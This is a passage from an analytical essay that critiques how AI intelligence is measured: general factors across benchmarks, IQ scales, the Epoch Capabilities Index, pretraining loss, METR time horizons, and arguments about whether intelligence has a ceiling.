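The first component accounted for 90% of the variance among AI models, compared with 40 to 60% among people, but the comparison is unfair because newer models are better at almost everything. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary would also be highly correlated, because both increase with age. Klingenberg's figure of 99% is high for the same reason, since it comes from growing animals.

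To correct for this, Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose per year and compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. All the correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the share fell to 77%. The 77% figure is the better one to quote, but it still isn't directly comparable with the human one, because models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and companies deliberately improve them on well-known benchmarks. The models also aren't independent of one another, since more than half of the 39 came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

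### Whether the general factor has weakened

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a comparison of four periods. That comparison leaves out GPQA Diamond, so it uses four benchmarks and 22 models.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
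| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the drop to a change in how companies build models. Until early 2024 they all built larger models and trained them on more data, so every ability rose together. Then they began to specialise, for example by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

This is plausible, but the 64% figure is very weak evidence for it. The last period has only four models, which the paper acknowledges is too few for Krakauer's significance test. For the seven models of mid-2024, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores on each benchmark, which removes any real relation between benchmarks. The first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a share more often with four models, so these four could be an odd sample from a population with a strong general factor, or a sample from a population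 with none.

The evidence for the drop between the two middle periods is stronger. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. But the drop may partly reflect tests that had become too easy, as average scores rose from 59% to 80%. When most models get nearly full marks, the remaining differences come largely from luck and errors in the answer key. These don't carry over from one test to another, so the correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer notes that benchmarks near their ceiling are useless for this kind of analysis.

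Krakauer also finds it significant that the benchmark weights in the first component shifted when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, entered the data, changing the component's direction by 6.4 degrees. Leaving out that one model turns the component by 5.6 degrees. A result that depends so heavily on one model is weak evidence that general intelligence in AI now means something different.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, while eight form 28. It says 42% of the possible scores are available, but 246 out of 546 is 45%. For the eight models of 2023 and early 2024, the second component's variance is 0.28 in the main text and 0.24 in the appendix. These errors do not undermine the finding that one component dominates, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

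### Reasoning and execution

After subtracting the first component, the general factor, Krakauer found two clusters of abilities. Scores on competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated at 0.59, and scores on grade-school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Correlations between the clusters were mostly negative, as low as −0.80 for arithmetic and science, and Krakauer concludes that improving one ability reduces another.

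Much of this apparent trade-off comes from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, the average correlation between the remaining scores has to be about −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

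The clusters themselves are more informative, because the calculation doesn't determine which pairs will stay positive. They suggest that models have different strengths. But when Krakauer removed only the time trend, arithmetic and advanced science still had a correlation of 0.47. Models that were good at one for their date therefore tended to be good at the other, which is hard to reconcile with a real trade-off between them.

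### What other studies of AI models found

Larger studies also find a dominant factor, but they differ on what it is. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published one in 2024, which Krakauer summarises. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran another as background for a new set of tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asked whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to.

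| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | A general factor with specialisation beneath it |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | General achievement |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | General capability |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share | Largely a stand-in for model size |

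Ilić and Gignac chose the word "achievement" because they thought the benchmarks mostly reflect acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning raises the same doubt. Scores alone cannot resolve it, because a model that had memorised a great deal might get the same marks as one that had reasoned its way to the answers.

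Kearns examined open models, which anyone can download, on puzzles ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, accounted for about 47% of the differences in the largest factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on each puzzle, the average correlation fell to 0.48. By the formula above, these averages correspond to shares of about 66% and 51%, so size explains some of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained.

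The general factor in AI models could still be real if it were linked to model size. If adding parameters improves performance on nearly every puzzle, size is a common cause of many abilities, much as age is in children. That would help explain why some models outperform others on so many tests at once, although it would not show that a larger model has a single all-purpose ability.

Kearns's preferred analysis treats model size as a cause of ability and rescales the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way progress flattens near full marks. The dominant factor then splits into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Rescaling the scores but ignoring size gives almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. The same set of answers can appear to show one dominant factor or two of similar importance, depending on how the researcher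 scales the scores.

The choice of tests matters too. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall results had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with those averages. With so few models, the second figure could be far off, but it suggests that a general factor in one collection of tests may have little to do with performance on a test outside it.

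Similarly, Dhar and colleagues found that the models that did best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily do best on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

### Why easy questions still catch out strong models

Models with a strong general factor can still fail at things that people find easy. The clearest recent evidence is a set of 544 simple questions that Google researchers published in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*). One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

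The researchers tested 18 models on questions grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly. These five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all the models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

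Some drop is inevitable when more answers have to be right. If errors fall at random, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make slips too, so they might not score higher than 86%. The researchers kept an initial question only if a failure would seem absurd and at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Because the exam was designed to find embarrassing weaknesses, it shows that they exist, but not how common they are among all the easy things a person might ask.

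People may already have lost their advantage over AI models on written questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, social understanding and verbal tricks. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it. The project's website used to say that people outperformed every model tested, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but that statement has now been crossed out.

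Vision remains more uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another November benchmark, divides seeing into 21 abilities, such as counting and colour perception. GPT-6 Astra led outright on 11 of them, and Qwen 3.8 Max, a Chinese model, on five. Astra did worse than Qwen on colour perception despite being stronger overall. So even on one fairly narrow kind of task, the best current AI model is not the best at every ability. Before the researchers added Astra, 16% of the questions had not been answered correctly by any of the eight models in three attempts each.

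Models from different companies also appear to have similar weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual tasks by cause. In 53% of them the model misread something visible in the picture, and in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Faulty abstract reasoning accounted for 5%. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models went wrong for the same reason.

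The version of a task that is harder for people may be easier for models. In the experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues, models did better at all three tests in text than in pictures. People averaged 81% on abstract patterns in pictures, but a small group who tried a version written in symbols got about 44%. In the search for tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Since it could carry out the search with the description, its difficulty was evidently with the pictures.

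### How a strong factor can coexist with an uneven profile

These weaknesses do not contradict the high shares of variance, because correlations depend on how models differ from one another. A weakness that all the models share does not affect the correlations. The following example compares three imaginary models with a typical person.

| | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 20 |
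| Model B | 80 | 30 |
| Model C | 90 | 40 |
| Person | 60 | 95 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated across the models, so the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet every model is better than the person at mathematics and far worse at vision. If we took another 20 points off every model's vision score, the first component would still account for 100%. A strong general factor among models is therefore not evidence against Griffiths's forecast of uneven AI. To test that forecast, we need to compare machines with people on each ability.

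A weak general factor would not rule out superintelligence either. Suppose a future group of models all score between 95 and 99 on four tests where people score 60, and a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on another. The first component would account for only about 25% of the variance in their scores, but every model would be far better than people on every test.

Krakauer takes the falling share as a sign that AI is heading toward a "society of minds" with many specialised abilities rather than toward AGI. But the share can fall while every ability improves. Average scores rose by 21 points between the two middle periods, and someone worried about what machines can do has more reason to watch the scores than the share.

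Averages hide weaknesses in a different way. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest ones. That difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model for a simple task such as reading delivery labels.

### What a high share of variance is good for

A high share is good evidence that a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on similar tests. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71, after removing the time trend, means results on one benchmark account for about half the variance in results on another (0.71 squared is 0.50). If a new model does unusually well on MATH for its release date, it will probably do well on GPQA Diamond too. This is evidence against the view that AI abilities are completely unrelated.

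The prediction becomes less reliable as tasks become less like the benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of written problems with answers that are easy to check. Correlations among written tests, however many, cannot show that the same factor extends to very different tasks, such as negotiating a treaty or running a company. The factor is also not evidence of transfer.

High correlations also make models easier to rank, but they do not give intelligence a unit. Krakauer converts the first component into a score from 0 to 100, setting Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models, at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-4 gets 58 and its successor GPT-4o gets 86. Llama 2 could write essays and answer questions, so a score of 0 does not mean no ability. The scores therefore do not mean that GPT-4o was one and a half times as intelligent as GPT-4.

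## Checking claims about how much smarter

Saying that GPT-4o was one and a half times as intelligent as GPT-4 would require a ratio scale with a true zero, like that of height. A weaker claim, such as that GPT-4o was more intelligent than GPT-4, requires only an order, like the places in a race, which shows who finished ahead but not by how much.

Claims about the size of a difference need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same difference everywhere. On the Celsius scale, for example, warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is just the point where water freezes. Measured from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, 20 degrees is only about 3.5% hotter than 10.

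| Claim about intelligence | What it needs | The same kind of claim about height |
|---|---|---|
| "Smarter" | An order | Ann is taller than Ben. |
| "A bigger leap" | An interval scale | Ann grew more last year than Ben did. |
| "Ten times smarter" | A ratio scale | The tree is ten times as tall as the shrub. |

Height supports all three claims, and people often talk about AI as if intelligence did too. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful". Exponential growth means growing by the same percentage in every period, and percentages make sense only on a scale with a true zero. The statement may well be true of the computing power behind the systems or the length of the tasks they can do, but "powerful" does not name a quantity anyone can plot.

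### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

Psychologists calculate IQ from rank, although it looks like a measurement in units. They give a test to a large sample, put the results in order, and convert each person's rank into a score so that the scores follow a bell curve. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

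The equal steps come from this conversion. If a publisher replaced the test with another that put the same people in the same order, everyone would keep the same IQ, even if their marks were spaced quite differently. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal by definition, and the test results can't show that they are equal increases in intelligence.

The zero point of the IQ scale is also a convention. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that psychologists could just as well have set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. A person with an IQ of 145 would then score 3, and dividing by the average would make that person infinitely smarter than normal. So an IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than average.

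Very high IQ scores also can't be calibrated, because there aren't enough people. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) ÷ 15 = 6.7 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about 1 person in 76 billion. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so no test-maker could find out which performance deserves that score. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, that is one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so no population could ever be large enough to calibrate such a score.

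Nobody has ever been three metres tall. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, a man of three metres would be about 18 standard deviations above average, which is far rarer than an IQ of 200. But we know exactly what three metres means, because we can measure a man's height with a tape without comparing him to anyone else.

An IQ score is based on how a person ranks among other people, so the scale ends near the top of the human range. Someone who predicts an AI with an IQ of 10,000 has therefore not said how intelligent it would be. This doesn't show that machines can't go far beyond people.

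### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks have a similar limit. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers need harder questions, and scores on the new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the old one. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number.

The method comes from item response theory, which testing companies use to compare people who have answered different questions. Epoch rates models and benchmarks together. A model gets a higher rating for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same benchmark. The formula is:

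score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the capability of model m.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is high if a small improvement in capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart.

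We can also use the formula in reverse to convert scores to capability. With a slope of 1, the capability gap between two scores is the difference in their log-odds, where the log-odds of a score p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

- From 50% to 55%: ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) − ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0.20
- From 90% to 95%: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) − ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 0.75

Five points near the top therefore count for nearly four times as much as five points in the middle. This is reasonable, since going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. But the exact ratio depends on the choice of curve. It would be 2.9 with a curve based on the normal distribution, and 1 with a straight line.

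The data do not show which curve is right. Lewis reports that the research paper behind the index compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends. The logistic curve explained 86% of the variation in scores and the straight line 87%.

Epoch also has to assume that one number is enough to describe a model, and that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. The strong general factor among AI models partly supports the first assumption. The data are sparse for such a demanding method. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

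As with IQ, the numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 2.7. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8 in Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025. Dividing 150 by 125.8 gives 1.19, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 was "19% smarter" than GPT-4 in any useful sense.

The index is more reliable for ranking models, as long as their scores are not too close. The same table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an error range from 149 to 157. The upper end of GPT-4's range is 132.7, so GPT-5.2 was clearly more capable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, but its range overlaps with GPT-5.2's, so even their order is uncertain.

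### Has progress sped up?

Most people who use the index want to know how fast AI is improving, which requires more than a ranking. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, progress sped up by 40% from October 2024.

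Lewis suspects that part of this speed-up comes from the benchmarks. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Similarly, if a school began to teach more mathematics and added more mathematics papers to its exams in the same year, average marks would rise faster than the pupils' overall education improved.

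Some evidence supports this. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, showed no speed-up. METR's tests may have the same flaw, because they combine a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from one set to the other at about the time of the apparent speed-up. If so, the two results do not confirm each other. Lewis admits that the analysis is far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if the benchmarks had improved and the models had also sped up.

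Anthropic has its own version of the index, which *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* traces to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on that model. Anthropic adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A claim about speed can also depend heavily on where the analyst divides the data. In the system card, progress appeared to have sped up 1.9 times if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it came with Opus 4.6.

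In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding is that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR discloses in the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

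### A measure that does not depend on benchmarks

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Unlike IQ or Epoch's index, loss has a natural zero, which would mean perfect prediction.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, taken from its own code, so a changing mix of benchmarks cannot explain the acceleration. But the sample was small, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure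 of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the essay, gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

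| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores 12 points below o3. So a measure with a true zero, such as loss, can still rank models incorrectly by ability if it is only loosely related to ability.

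Kaplan also objected that companies can change the loss figure by how they arrange training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even if we measured a model's loss perfectly, we would not know from it what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which also has a real unit and some connection with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as smart.

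### METR's time horizon

METR has a measure that is closer to useful work. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it with almost the same curve as Epoch's:

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance falls as tasks get longer.

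This measure has a real unit, the minute, and a real zero. Lewis gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 as 719 minutes, so it is meaningful to say that Opus 4.6 could do tasks about two and a half times as long.

It would be odd to conclude that Opus 4.6 was two and a half times as capable as Opus 4.5. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's total of 293 minutes, so one upgrade would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The comparison is less extreme if we require success 80% of the time, but a similar result follows for any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as the previous total.

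Lewis suggests that the doubling occurs partly because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task becomes harder for them. A mathematics student might take an hour to solve an exam problem that would take most other people weeks of study, but we would hesitate to call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If capability follows the logarithm of the time horizon rather than the time horizon itself, exponential growth in minutes becomes steady growth in capability, and the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was 1.3 doublings.

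The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

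The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do timed tasks. If all the times were off by the same factor, the horizons would change but their doubling time would not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which the analysis did not test.

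The biggest limitation is that METR's earlier tasks were mostly ones where a computer can check the answer. METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that needed more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

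Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint using company data. Naam estimated from index scores that in September 2026 the best models should have succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI reported for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and some requests in real work may be impossible for anyone. But a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any day's work.

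### Whether capability has a good y-axis

Epoch's index shows capability rising along fairly straight lines, while METR's chart in minutes shows it curving sharply upward. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that no axis we have can show which shape is the true one.

The argument depends on two links. The first is between a measurement and what it measures, such as marks on a mathematics test and skill at answering test questions. The second is between that skill and what we care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough to rank people, so if I score higher than you, I am probably better at mathematics. But a score of 6 out of 10 does not mean I am 50% better than someone who scored 4. That would follow only if both links were almost exact.

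Differences in ability can sometimes be stated as a ratio. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a champion. Football is more typical. Zinedine Zidane was much better than an ordinary professional, but he did not run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the difference.

Chess comes closer, because chess ratings translate into chances of winning. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, whoever the players are. But the best programs now never lose to a human, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. They win mainly because people eventually make a clear mistake and the programs do not.

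One reader of the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replied that contrasting the two graphs is a mistake, because steady progress on the index is the same as exponential progress in the time horizon. Lewis largely holds the same view. This view explains how both graphs can be accurate, but someone who wants to know whether AI is improving steadily or explosively still has to choose between them.

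Another reader objected that temperature is no different. Even with a true zero, we could decide that warming from 10 to 100 kelvins is as big a step as warming from 100 to 1,000. Scientists chose a scale because it was useful. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that the units of intelligence must come from nature. But the kelvin is useful because it appears in simple physical laws, such as the one relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure. Lewis notes that early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, and that theory and measurement improved together until the readings agreed. Researchers have found fairly regular laws for pretraining loss, but no comparable law connects an index score with what a model can do in the world.

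Lewis falls back on economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, and on asking about specific risks where possible. A reader replied that revenue is a nice number, and that if its trend continues, Anthropic will earn as much as the rest of the world economy within about three years. Extending a trend isn't safe just because it is measured in dollars, which have a unit and a zero.

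The advice to ask narrower questions still holds despite these objections. For example, we can test whether a model can find a serious flaw in a bank's software without deciding how intelligent the model is.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Bostrom's picture of the mouse, the village idiot and Witten (Einstein in other versions) has the same problem. It suggests that AI will pass quickly from dull to brilliant. The made-up scores below show why a ranking alone cannot support that forecast.

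| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 2 |
| Village idiot | 100 | 1,024 |
| Einstein | 130 | 8,192 |

Scale B doubles for every ten points on scale A, so the mouse and the two people come in the same order on both. On scale A, the gap between the mouse and the village idiot is three times the gap between the two people, but on scale B the gap between the two people is about seven times the gap between the mouse and the village idiot.

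Some reasons favor something like scale A. The village idiot and Einstein have brains of the same design, and both can talk, count and plan for next year. We can also rank some gaps without a unit. Lewis's example is that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, and hardly anyone would need an index to see it. Even Davis grants that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is the smaller one.

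But a forecast about AI depends on how much work it takes to get a machine from one level to the other. AI Impacts objects that two brains with similar designs may not be similarly hard for a machine to match. Two cars of the same model may differ only in a blocked fuel pipe, yet one wins races and the other hardly moves. An engineer building a completely different kind of vehicle could not assume that it would overtake the fast car soon after catching up with the slow one.

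Chess programs took 30 years to get from beating an amateur in a tournament game (Mac Hack, 1967) to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov (Deep Blue, 1997). In software, machines may cross the human range much faster. METR's engineers were ten times as fast as its hired testers, though largely because they knew the code. At one doubling every four months, which Newsroom America gives as the trend in METR's original chart, machines would close a tenfold gap in about 13 months.

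Some gaps in ability have no finite size when measured by how long people would need to do the same work. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If most never would have, then by this measure Einstein was further from an average physicist than that physicist was from someone who needed a month to solve an ordinary textbook problem. People who expect AI to go from ordinary to brilliant within moments therefore need evidence about how machines improve at the task, which the similarity of human brains does not provide.

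## Checking claims about a ceiling and about self-improvement

How far machines can go beyond people depends partly on whether intelligence has a maximum, and how fast they get there depends partly on whether a smarter machine can build a still smarter one. Height has no maximum and does not increase itself, but intelligence may differ in both respects. Some critics think intelligence has a maximum and that people are already near it. Many of those who fear superintelligence think intelligence can increase itself.

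### Chollet's ball

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, objected in 2026 to treating it as an "unbounded scalar stat, like height". In the same remark, which Towell quotes at length, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. It converts experience into the ability to deal with new situations, and even a perfect learner can get only so much from a given amount of experience. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because more polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

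One measure of roundness compares the surface area of a sphere with that of another shape of the same volume. A cube scores 0.81, a twenty-sided die 0.94 and a sphere 1, so polishing the die can add at most 0.06 to its score. Towell takes Chollet to mean that people, like the die, are already close to the limit, in their case the limit of learning efficiency. If a perfect learner needed 80 examples where a person needs 100, its efficiency alone would be little cause for worry.

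But a limit on a ratio does not limit the total. A wind turbine can capture at most 59% of the energy in the wind that blows through it, and good turbines already capture 45% or more. Engineers still build far more powerful ones, because a rotor twice as wide sweeps four times the area. Similarly, even if a machine learned no more efficiently than a person, it could take in much more experience, work through it faster and pass on what it learned to thousands of copies of itself.

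Bostrom's 2014 book separates these advantages. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Chollet's bound applies only to quality. He regards speed and memory as separate from intelligence, and says that machines' advantages there are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". A notebook improves a person's memory, but no tool lets a person think a thousand times faster or make copies of an experienced colleague. People worried about what machines could do need not care which of these advantages counts as intelligence.

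### Best at which problems?

Towell accepts that learning efficiency has a maximum and that people do well by that standard, but denies that this makes human minds nearly optimal in general. No learner does best on every possible problem, so an optimum exists only relative to some set of problems. Evolution fitted our minds to our ancestors' problems, such as keeping track of about seven people or carrying out a job in about seven steps. We can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which forces us to simplify. Simplifying works well when a problem can be split into small pieces, but badly for predicting a protein's shape, where thousands of parts all affect one another. Researchers with supercomputers spent decades on that problem before AlphaFold solved it.

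Towell also denies that a notebook removes the limit. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to think about them seven at a time, and so can't see a pattern that involves all 500. This goes too far, because people can check some of these patterns step by step on paper. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an even number of 500 switches are up. We can't learn anything about the lamp from any seven switches, but anyone who suspects the rule can check it by counting with a pencil. Towell is right that people might never suspect a more complicated rule, and proteins probably follow no rule as simple as the lamp's.

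AlphaFold is strong evidence that people are far from the best possible at predicting protein structures, an important task. It is weaker evidence about learning efficiency, because it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, far more than anyone could study closely. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold does well because it learned from so much data, and not because it learns especially efficiently.

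### Could the limit be us?

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that reason is presumably finite because science knows of no infinite physical quantity. He lists temperature, space, time and speed as examples of finite quantities, though astronomers do not know whether space is finite. He then asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at or near the limit.

A limit can exist and still be very far off. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. Kelly's question is still fair, because Yudkowsky and others have often assumed there is a lot of room above us. For example, *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) has a drawing much like Bostrom's picture of the village idiot and Einstein. The drawing illustrates that assumption but gives no evidence for it.

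Better evidence comes from the physical constraints on human brains, which run on about 20 watts, have to fit through a birth canal, and send signals far more slowly than computers do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that machines may well run into limits too, but that nothing puts those limits close to the human range. Bostrom adds that people probably started a technological civilisation not long after they became clever enough to do so. If so, human intelligence is more likely to be near the minimum needed to start such a civilisation than near the maximum possible.

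Kelly's own examples also count against the suggestion that each separate ability is limited to the human level. He calls a calculator a genius at mathematics and thinks squirrels remember acorns better than we do. His list of possible future minds includes one "like a human mind, just faster in answering", which he considers the easiest to imagine. A fast enough version would be a speed superintelligence. Such a limit is more plausible for abilities such as scientific reasoning, in which neither calculators nor squirrels rival us.

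### Are people universal explainers?

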